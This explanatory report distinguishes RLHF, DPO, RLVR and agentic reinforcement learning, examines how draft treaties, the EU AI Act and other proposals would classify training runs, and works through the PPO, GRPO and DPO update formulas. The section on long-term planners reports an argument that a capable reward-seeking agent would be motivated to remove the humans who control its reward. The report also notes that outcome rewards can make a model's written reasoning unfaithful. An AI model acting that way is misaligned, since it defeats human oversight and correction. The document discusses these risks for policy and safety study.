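# Telling apart preference optimization, reasoning reinforcement learning and agentic reinforcement learning in training declarations

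## What post-training is and the four names used for it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software. Four names for its methods recur in the literature: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO), reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL).

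The names matter outside engineering because some proposals to restrict AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) would have developers file a training declaration, a statement to a regulator or treaty body of how they train a model or plan to. Suppose such a rule allowed preference training, in which a model learns which of two replies people like better, but restricted agentic training, in which it learns to act. For many runs, a developer who describes the run honestly and an inspector who reads the description would put it under the same heading. For others, they could disagree without either being mistaken, because the four names are not categories in a single classification.

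### What pre-training leaves undone

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training changes the weights to shift the probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs.

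Pre-training shifts a model's probabilities towards whatever token came next in the collected text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Lambert (2025) gives an example near the start of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two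 terms, and stopped.

Lambert generally thinks that post-training mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has, but he limits this view to lighter recipes, and the amount of computing used has grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to pre-train the underlying model. By 2026, according to Lambert, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours. A rule on post-training therefore covers more than a model's tone and manners.

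The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good outputs, from human writers or other models, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to reproduce them. The operation is the same as in pre-training, but the text is better chosen. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. SFT is limited because it works only by imitation, so developers can show the model what to write but can't tell it that some other output was bad.

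### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on example answers. For example, the prompt might be "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The training program has the model answer four times, and the answers differ because the model picks tokens by probability. If three answers end in 2 hours 25 minutes and one in 3 hours 25 minutes, the program scores the three right answers 1 and the wrong one 0. It then changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens in the right answers become more probable and those in the wrong answer less probable. The program repeats this process thousands of times with other prompts.

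The training needed only a way to score what the model produced, so nobody had to write out an example solution. Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, an online overview of the field, describes the procedure as alternating between sampling a batch of attempts and computing a weight change from them. The formula for computing the weight change is the update rule. Two common update rules are PPO, which also trains an estimate of how well an attempt is likely to turn out, and GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, much as in the train example.

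An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward, and a trajectory is the complete record of that attempt. Learning is on-policy when the attempts come from the current model, as they do here, and offline when they come from a fixed dataset collected beforehand.

### Four names and where they came from

RLHF is used when no program can score a model's replies. Suppose someone writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One draft reply tells them to practise a few times and stop overthinking it, while another acknowledges that it sounds stressful and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. A person can say which is better, and with enough of these judgements developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores replies during reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40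 contractors, trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on another 31,000. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

InstructGPT made the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" familiar, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT repeated it, but the paper did not coin it. Ouyang and colleagues credit the technique to earlier work, going back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). Lambert notes that in its early days the method was often called "reinforcement learning from human preferences". Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and asking which was better. People judged less than 1% of the agent's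 interactions with its environment, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours. So the method started as a way to train systems that act step by step, though a rule-writer might take it for the harmless, conversational one. Lambert's list of later applications to language models includes WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of a web browser.

DPO uses the same kind of judgement, but it has no separate reward model and the model writes nothing during training. A company might, for example, have a file of old customer questions, each with two replies and a mark against the better one. DPO changes the weights directly so that the marked reply becomes more probable relative to the other. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues named the method for this directness and described it as free of reinforcement learning,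 while showing that it aims at the same objective as RLHF. Lambert dates its breakthrough to the end of 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 used it with a lower learning rate (smaller weight changes at each step).

Sources disagree on whether DPO counts as a kind of RLHF, or even as reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's documentation page *Training Approaches* follows Rafailov and colleagues in treating DPO as a way around the reinforcement learning loop. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of the field, lists DPO with PPO and GRPO as a reinforcement learning algorithm. A footnote in the survey describes DPO as another optimization objective within RLHF that should be distinguished from "pure" RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues have the better case on the mechanics, since in DPO the model makes no attempts to be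 scored. But usage is loose, and a declaration form with one box marked "RLHF" would collect both DPO and "pure" RLHF runs.

In RLVR, the score comes from a check. The train question above is an RLVR task because a program can compare the final answer with a key. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name that November in *Tülu 3*, the report on the Allen Institute's models. They called it reinforcement learning "with" verifiable rewards, though many later writers say "from". They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. Their training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that a program can verify, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs. A correct output earned a reward of 10, and any other output earned 0.

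The name RLVR is also newer than the practice. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that other groups had already trained models this way on mathematics and on feedback from running code. They claimed two things as new, covering several kinds of task and making the method one stage in training a general-purpose model. The name then spread with DeepSeek's R1, which used such rewards on a much larger scale to lengthen and improve the reasoning a model writes before its answer. People often call this reasoning reinforcement learning, or reasoning RL, and use the term interchangeably with RLVR. But RLVR can also reward things that take hardly any reasoning, such as writing the requested number of paragraphs.

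Finally, agentic RL is training on tasks that a model cannot finish in one go. For example, the prompt might be a report of a bug in a software repository. The model writes a request to open a file, and a program outside the model returns the file's contents. The model then proposes an edit, asks to run the tests, receives an error message, and tries a different edit. The episode ends when the tests pass or the model reaches a limit on the number of tries. Each stretch of model output before an outside reply is a turn, and whatever replies is the environment, which could also be a search engine or a simulated user. The train example had one turn, and the only reply was the score.

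This kind of environment also keeps changes, such as edits to a file. Wolfe explains that every attempt therefore needs its own isolated copy of the repository, so that one attempt's mistakes don't affect another attempt. A single round of training may need thousands of copies at once. According to Wolfe, training updates the weights in much the same way for agents as for models that answer once, and the main difference is how the attempts are generated.

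The origin of the last of these names is the hardest to trace. Zhang and colleagues defined it in September 2025 in terms of a model that makes a sequence of decisions in an environment it can only partly observe. They do not claim to have invented the phrase, and they drew on more than five hundred existing works, so it was probably first used before 2025.

### Names that sort by different properties

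Set side by side, the four names turn out to describe different parts of a training run.

| Name | Date attached to it | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2022 for InstructGPT; method from 2017 | Source of the reward: human judgements, through a reward model | Number of turns, update rule |
| DPO | 2023 | Loss function (the quantity that training reduces), applied to pairs of outputs | Who or what judged the pairs, and what tasks they show |
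| RLVR | 2024 | Source of the reward: a check | Number of turns, update rule, subject matter |
| Agentic RL | 2025, for the definition | Episode structure: several turns, with replies from an environment | Source of the reward, update rule |

Reasoning RL would add a further property, the ability that developers hope to improve. PPO and GRPO are update rules, and their names hardly help to tell the kinds of training apart. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO with a reward model, Lambert and colleagues used it with an answer key, and Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2, a recent model, chose PPO over GRPO for long agentic tasks.

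Since the properties are separate, one run can have several names. Wolfe describes one example, ToRL. Its developers trained a base model with GRPO on about 29,000 competition mathematics questions. The model could write code while working on a problem; the training program then paused the model, ran the code in a sandbox, pasted the result into the text and let the model continue. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key, which makes the run RLVR. It is also reasoning RL in the ordinary sense, and it is agentic RL because an environment replies before the answer is finished, although most of the experiments allowed only one piece of code per problem. A developer could therefore accurately declare the run as "reasoning training with verifiable rewards", and an inspector could accurately label it "agentic".

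The published classifications do not settle such cases, partly because they divide post-training differently. *What I Learned from RL and Agentic RL Interview Questions*, a 2026 study guide by jxzhangjhu, treats the difference between learned and verifiable rewards as the most important division. The survey by Zhang and colleagues instead separates agentic RL from all training that ends after one response, which it calls "preference-based" even when the reward comes from a rule-based checker. Mathematics training with an answer key and no tools therefore counts as preference training in the survey but as its opposite in the study guide. Under the survey's scheme, a rule that allowed preference training would allow this training too. The survey is also not entirely consistent, since it lists reasoning among the abilities that agentic RL develops but excludes reinforcement learning for better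 scores on static benchmarks from its scope.

The names apply to runs, but a regulator will usually care about a model, which can be the product of several runs. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, with each stage starting from the weights produced by the previous one. A full description of its training would include the starting model, the data, the reward, the episode structure, the update rule and the order of the stages.

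A legal distinction between preference, reasoning and agentic training could rest on four parts of a training recipe. The first is the weight update, the formula that turns scored attempts or stored pairs into new weights. The second is the source of the examples, which may be a fixed file or the model's own fresh output. The third is the source of the reward, which may be a person, a model that imitates people's judgements, or a check. The fourth is the episode structure, which determines whether anything outside the model replies before the attempt ends.

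## What rules and proposals ask developers to declare

Proposals to control AI training differ in how much of a recipe a developer would have to describe. Some require the training code. Others require a written description, a count of arithmetic operations, or a list of the actions the finished system may take.

Suppose a company trains an existing language model in two stages, first with DPO on pairs of customer-service replies marked to show which is preferred, then with GRPO on repairing bugs in software repositories over many turns. Most people would call the first stage preference training and the second agentic RL. Whether inspectors have to tell the two stages apart depends on the rule's wording.

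*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed wording. It is a draft treaty with commentary by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because it thinks such AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and some research, and an international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would check compliance. The team acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and calls many of its numbers guesses.

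### Which training runs count

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including its weights, by gradient-based or other learning methods. Their examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both of the company's stages are therefore training runs, and so is plain supervised fine-tuning. Writing a better prompt is not a training run because it doesn't change the weights.

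Under the definitions, post-training is any training run that comes after a model's pre-training, or any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The label depends on the order of events, so reinforcement learning can count as pre-training if a developer does it before adapting the model to particular tasks or fields. The company's DPO and GRPO stages both come after pre-training, so both count as post-training, with no distinction between them.

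The treaty would sort runs by size instead. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip.

| Size of the training run | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, any training | Ban |

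The Technical Body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

These limits would affect post-training that developers already do. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.8 million GPU hours to pre-train, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour. At that rate, R1's 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning come to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the post-training limit. The experiments of 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours that Lambert describes would come to between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, so developers would have to report nearly all of them. These figures are rough because the rate varies with the chips and software. The definitions also don't make clear whether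 the computing used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning counts together with the computing used to change the weights.

The wording of the post-training limit is broader than its purpose. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say they intend it for models finished before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 such models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop people from making large changes to them. But Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the limit, which would include post-training a new model that the inspectors had approved.

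Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict these in advance. They also argue that numerical caps avoid disputes over wording, and they cite as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An inspector who counts operations doesn't have to decide whether a run is agentic. The drawback is that a small company could train a model to act in software repositories without telling anyone, while a large, uneventful preference run would need approval from two governments.

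### Code, data and written descriptions

A government would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP to the Technical Body before the run starts. The report would contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. Scher and colleagues try to protect trade secrets and personal data by having staff read the material under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The Technical Body would also agree in advance on small changes that the developer could make during training.

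With that much access, the name of a method hardly matters. In the company's case, an inspector could read the marked pairs of replies, the GRPO code, and the program that converts test results into a reward, and see that the model receives one kind of feedback in the first stage and another in the second. Access to the environment is less certain, because Article IV does not mention it. Much of an agentic recipe may be outside what engineers ordinarily call training code or training data, such as in the sandbox software or in a second model that plays the user. The Technical Body could still request these, because it could ask for any additional documentation about the run.

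The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, is much less demanding on this point. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research, explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model to have "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers, the companies that supply such models, must produce technical documentation, and Annex XI of the Act lists "training methodologies and techniques" among its contents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form, in which a provider describes its training in its own words.

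The phrase in Annex XI covers every method in this field, but it doesn't set how much detail a provider must give about them. A company that trained its model to act in an environment could truthfully write "supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning". A second company might give the same answer after training its model on school mathematics with an answer key and no tools. A reader of the two forms would not learn that only the first model had practised acting in an environment.

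### A list of approved techniques

The draft treaty requires someone to judge techniques one by one. The Technical Body would keep a list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, and developers could use only those methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before approving a run.

Scher and colleagues define "methods used to create frontier models" broadly. Their examples include model architectures, ways of dividing text into tokens, data selection, ways of spreading work across many chips, and training algorithms, such as those for reinforcement learning. Post-training methods also count. An update rule such as GRPO would clearly be a method, but it is less clear whether a reward from unit tests is one, or whether a limit of 50 turns per episode is part of one.

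The wording of the list's entries would therefore affect which training runs pass inspection. If one entry were "GRPO", the inspectors would have to pass both the company's bug-repair training and the other company's mathematics training, because the two use the same update rule. If the entry were "GRPO on tasks with a single response", the bug-repair training would fail. Scher and colleagues do not propose any entries, and neither their definitions nor Article IV contains a test for whether two runs use the same technique or two closely related ones.

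The list's purpose helps explain this gap. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about new algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, so a fixed FLOP limit would become weaker over time. An unfamiliar method in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors therefore need to tell old methods from new ones, and agentic training with a well-known algorithm might count as old. A government that wanted to restrict agents specifically would need a different list.

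Article VIII restricts research that improves the training of general-purpose systems if it would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The company could argue that bug repair is an application. An inspector could reply that a model that gets better at long software tasks also gets better at many other tasks, possibly including AI research.

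Scher and colleagues would leave such disputes to a research division of the Technical Body, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and move the boundaries as circumstances change. The Technical Body's head could make urgent changes immediately, but keeping them beyond 30 days would require the consent of both the United States and China. A developer could therefore get a ruling on an unclear case, but could not always work out the answer from the text alone.

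### Prohibiting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which they define by how the agents choose actions. Their argument starts from reinforcement learning. If developers give a very capable system the goal of maximising its reward, and the people in charge may withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process if it can. Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive arises for long-term planners in general, including those made without reinforcement learning, and that safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger.

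In a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that lawmakers could write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law. Such an agent is an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are his central example. He admitted that some systems that meet the definition could be harmless, or even wonderful, but objected that nobody yet knows how to build those reliably.

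Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act only about as competently as a person, however good the imitation becomes. Supervised fine-tuning on human writing fits this exemption. He says chatbots trained with RLHF are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, because most of their strength comes from imitating human text. He did not discuss DPO in the interview, but the company's first stage is probably closer to the exempt systems, because a DPO run has no episodes in which the model could seek a reward.

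The bug-repair stage is closer to the prohibited side, because the reward comes only after many actions and the model is learning to choose actions that pay off later. But Cohen and his co-authors would prohibit only "sufficiently capable" planners, and their definition sets no minimum length for a long horizon. An hour-long episode could count as long or short, depending on whether it is compared with a chat reply or a business plan. Cohen has also proposed a design he regards as much safer, in which an agent would work in a sealed room and seek only reward within the current episode, which would end before anyone opened the door. To apply his reasoning, a regulator would have to know how long the episodes are and what the agent can affect before they end, neither of which can be learned from a method's name.

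In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators use proxies for capability by listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training regime needed to produce an agent that has them. He thinks a FLOP threshold is crude but usable. He was unwilling to commit to a number, but thought the exponent might be in the twenties or thirties. He expects any such boundary to catch some harmless systems. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting for long-term planning agents, together with controls on their production.

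Cohen partly concedes a difficulty with the exemption for imitation. To predict human text extremely well, a model might need abilities that no human has, even though the text it produces looks ordinary. Further training towards a different objective could then bring out those abilities. An exempt model could therefore become a planner after a post-training run that was small compared with its pre-training, so a declaration would have to name the starting model as well.

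### Counting actions instead of naming methods

Osogami shares the concern about long-term planners but thinks regulators should look at what agents do, however their developers made them. He has two main reasons. First, the amount of training compute can be misleading, because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation at the time of use, such as searching through many possible plans. Second, the distinction between training and use may disappear. An agent could find a good series of steps by searching and then fine-tune its own model to produce the whole series at once. A declaration filed before release would then no longer describe how the agent learned what it knows.

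Osogami's alternative is to limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that every series of *T* − 1 actions carries a very low risk of catastrophe. If experience showed that 20 consecutive actions were very safe, regulators could allow 21. He compares this to accepting models that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train after good experience with models at 10²⁴.

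The result depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software, and leaving out steps with a negligible effect outside the model, such as generating single tokens. The bug-repair model writes thousands of tokens, but if it opens a file, edits it, runs the tests and edits the file again, it has taken four actions. With a limit of three, it would have to consult a person before the second edit.

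Under his scheme, a developer or the company deploying the agent would submit three things to the regulator:

- a description of the actions the agent may take on its own;
- the maximum number of actions before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the company counts them;
- evidence that shorter series of actions are safe, such as test results and performance records.

The company would not have to mention DPO or GRPO. Osogami claims only that more dangerous series of actions become possible as the permitted length grows, not that length measures risk directly. He wants the method used alongside limits on training compute. One weakness is that agents can cooperate. He would count their actions together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

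### Drawing the line by purpose

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online forum post from around the end of 2024, takes nearly the opposite position to Osogami's. It raises relatively little concern about systems that use tools, as long as the model inside them is a language model with only light fine-tuning. Its concern is how the model itself was trained. It accepts RLHF and similar techniques if their purpose is to make a model helpful and they don't dramatically improve its capabilities. It rejects "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving complex problems in order to make it more capable.

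The argument is that training a model to imitate human text does little to encourage it to exceed human ability or plan ahead, while rewarding it for final results does encourage planning. Such rewards may also make the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it reached an answer, because training favours whatever text leads to success. In the comments, the author ranks reinforcement learning (RL) on real-world tasks as more dangerous than RL on mathematics, and plain language modelling as the least dangerous of the three. This ranking roughly matches the distinction between agentic RL, reasoning RL and ordinary pre-training.

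One commenter asked why open-ended reinforcement learning would teach a model to plan when RLHF, which is also reinforcement learning, would not. The author answered that planning helps solve complex problems but doesn't help much in writing a passage that a person will like. This is plausible for short replies but less so for long tasks. In WebGPT, for example, human judgements of the final answer could reward a good series of searches. Another objection was that a capable model can be turned into an agent with little more than a prompt and some tools, so restricting how developers train models would not stop people from using agents.

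Purpose is also hard to infer from a training recipe. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3, for example, used the same update rule in a single run on mathematics problems, which look like capability training, and checkable instructions, which look like helpfulness training. The author's condition that a technique must not dramatically enhance capabilities concerns results rather than purpose. A developer could declare its purpose before training but would learn only afterwards whether the run had met that condition.

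Laboratories used their own categories when they paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI named "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning in one pause and tool use, "defined broadly", in another. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The first category is based on the training's purpose, the second on what the model can do during a run, and the third on the setting in which the model practises. If "deployment-focused" means training that prepares a model for release, it could include the company's DPO stage, which uses no tools. The bug-repair stage would count as tool use under almost any definition, but it would fall within Anthropic's category only if someone judged its repositories and sandboxes to be higher-risk.

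## The weight update: what PPO, GRPO and DPO have in common

Each training step ends with a program raising or lowering each of the model's weights by an amount that the update rule determines. The company that trains first on pairs of customer-service replies and then on bug repair would use DPO for the first stage and GRPO for the second, and a list of approved techniques could name either. But these names are a poor way to tell the stages apart, because the two formulas do much the same thing to the weights.

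### The policy gradient

Suppose the model answers the question about the train journey. The probability of its answer *o*, written π(o), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Programs use the logarithm, log π(o), because it turns the product into a sum. The gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log π(o), lists the rate at which log π(o) would rise if each weight rose. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the weights makes the answer more probable, and subtracting it makes the answer less probable.

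Reinforcement learning aims to raise the model's average reward. If R(o) is the reward for an answer, the average is a sum over all the answers the model might give:

average reward = Σ π(o) × R(o)

Only π(o) depends on the weights, so the gradient of the average is:

Σ R(o) × ∇π(o) = Σ π(o) × R(o) × ∇ log π(o)

The second step works because ∇ log π(o) equals ∇π(o) divided by π(o). The right-hand side is again an average over the model's own answers. A program can therefore compute an estimate of it, called the policy gradient, by sampling a few answers, multiplying each answer's log-probability gradient by its reward, and taking the mean.

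Raw rewards make the gradient estimate noisy. If every answer received a reward of either 10 or 11, training would raise the probability of every answer it sampled, and the difference between good and bad answers would show only after many samples. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. This doesn't change the average direction of the update. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the log-probability gradients average to zero over the model's own answers. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, A, which measures how much better an answer did than expected.

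PPO and GRPO both start from this estimate. They differ mainly in how they calculate A.

### PPO: a limit on each step and a learned baseline

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*) developed PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games. Their formulas use a state and an action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

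They wanted to make several weight changes from each batch of attempts, because collecting attempts is expensive. After the first change, however, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the batch, and repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often changed it so much that performance collapsed. PPO keeps track of the drift with a ratio, r, the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the old model gave it. It then maximises the average of:

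min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps r within a narrow band, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2 for a typical ε of 0.2. If a token with an advantage of +1 has become 1.3 times as probable as before, the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2 is 1.2. That value stays the same if the token becomes even more probable, so the gradient is zero and the token has no further effect on the update. If the advantage is −1 instead, the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2 is −1.3, and training continues to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops the model from moving too far in a direction that seems to improve the objective, but still allows it to correct a mistake.

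Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without any limit averaged −0.39 because it finished far below random behaviour on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to an older approach that explicitly calculated how far the model could safely move.

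PPO's baseline comes from a separate neural network, the value model, which learns to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 when an answer about the train begins and 0.9 once the language model has counted the whole hours correctly. If the final answer is right and the reward is 1, the early tokens have an advantage of +0.5 and the later ones +0.1. If the answer is wrong and the reward is 0, the advantages are −0.5 and −0.9, so the update penalizes the later tokens, which contain the mistake, more heavily.

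Developers who use PPO on language models usually add a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a coefficient β. Ouyang and colleagues subtract it from the reward at each token. This discourages the model from producing odd outputs that a reward model scores too highly.

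### GRPO: other answers as the baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the value model. It is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train accurately, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer *i* is:

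A = (reward of answer *i* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to the train question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the average. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. In the earlier example, with three right answers and one wrong one, each right answer would have +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare mistakes and rare successes therefore count heavily. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

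This calculation removes the scale of the reward. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 10, the scale that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, also give +1, −1, −1 and +1. So do scores of 2.1, 1.3, 1.3 and 2.1 from a reward model trained on human preferences. The program then uses these values to change the weights in the same way, whether they came from an answer key or a reward model.

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of the reward. It also averages over the tokens of each answer so that long answers don't dominate. The DeepSeek researchers applied it to a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 sampled answers to each. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. They also described a version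 that scores each reasoning step, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages.

### DPO: a pair and a frozen copy

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from PPO's objective in RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Nothing in DPO's formula resembles a sampled attempt or a reward, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the derivation.

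1. The problem has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer the probability π_ref(o) × exp(R(o) ÷ β) ÷ Z, where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving this for the reward gives R(o) = β × log(π(o) ÷ π_ref(o)) + β × log Z. A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer.
3. RLHF assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply *w* to reply *l* is σ(R(w) − R(l)). The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal.
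4. Substituting the implied rewards removes Z, which nobody could calculate in practice, because it appears in both rewards and cancels.

What remains is a loss that a program can compute from a stored pair:

loss = −log σ(z), where z = β × [ log(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)) ]

The two logarithms are log-ratios, which measure how much more or less probable each reply is under the trained model than under the reference model. Training reduces the loss by raising the log-ratio of the preferred reply relative to the other. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to supervised learning because the procedure needs only a file of pairs and a frozen copy of the model.

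The gradient takes one more line. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model never changes, so only log π(w) and log π(l) respond to the weights. A step that reduces the loss therefore moves the weights by:

β × σ(−z) × ∇ log π(w) − β × σ(−z) × ∇ log π(l)

DPO's gradient has the same components as the policy gradient. It raises the log-probability of one output and lowers that of another, each by a calculated amount.

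Suppose the company has a marked pair and has already trained for a while. The preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The other reply has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 37% as probable as under the reference model. With β at 0.1, z is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and σ(−0.3) is about 0.43. The preferred reply has a weight of +0.43 and the other −0.43, before multiplying by the constant β. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the weights are ±0.5. The weights shrink as the model learns to favour the preferred reply, so a pair it has already learned well has little further effect.

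### The shared form

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, a paper that proposes another update rule, put SFT, GRPO and DPO into a single expression. In each case, the change to the model is proportional to:

Σ w × ∇ log π(o)

The sum runs over the outputs in a batch, and each output has its own weight, *w*. This weight is the importance of an example, not one of the model's adjustable numbers. The examples above give these values of *w*.

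| Update rule | Outputs in the example | Value of *w* for each |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One demonstration | +1 |
| GRPO | Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| DPO | One pair, log-ratios +2 and −1, β = 0.1 | +0.43, −0.43 (times β) |
| PPO | One right answer, with predictions of 0.5 and then 0.9 | +0.5 for early tokens, +0.1 for later ones |

Zhang, Hong and colleagues leave the constant factor β out of DPO's weights, while other researchers include it. Including it scales the update without changing its direction, and a developer can compensate by changing the learning rate.

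GRPO most resembles DPO when it samples only two answers. If one is right and the other wrong, the average reward is 0.5 and the weights are always +1 and −1, which are equal and opposite, as in DPO. The remaining difference is that DPO's weights shrink during training.

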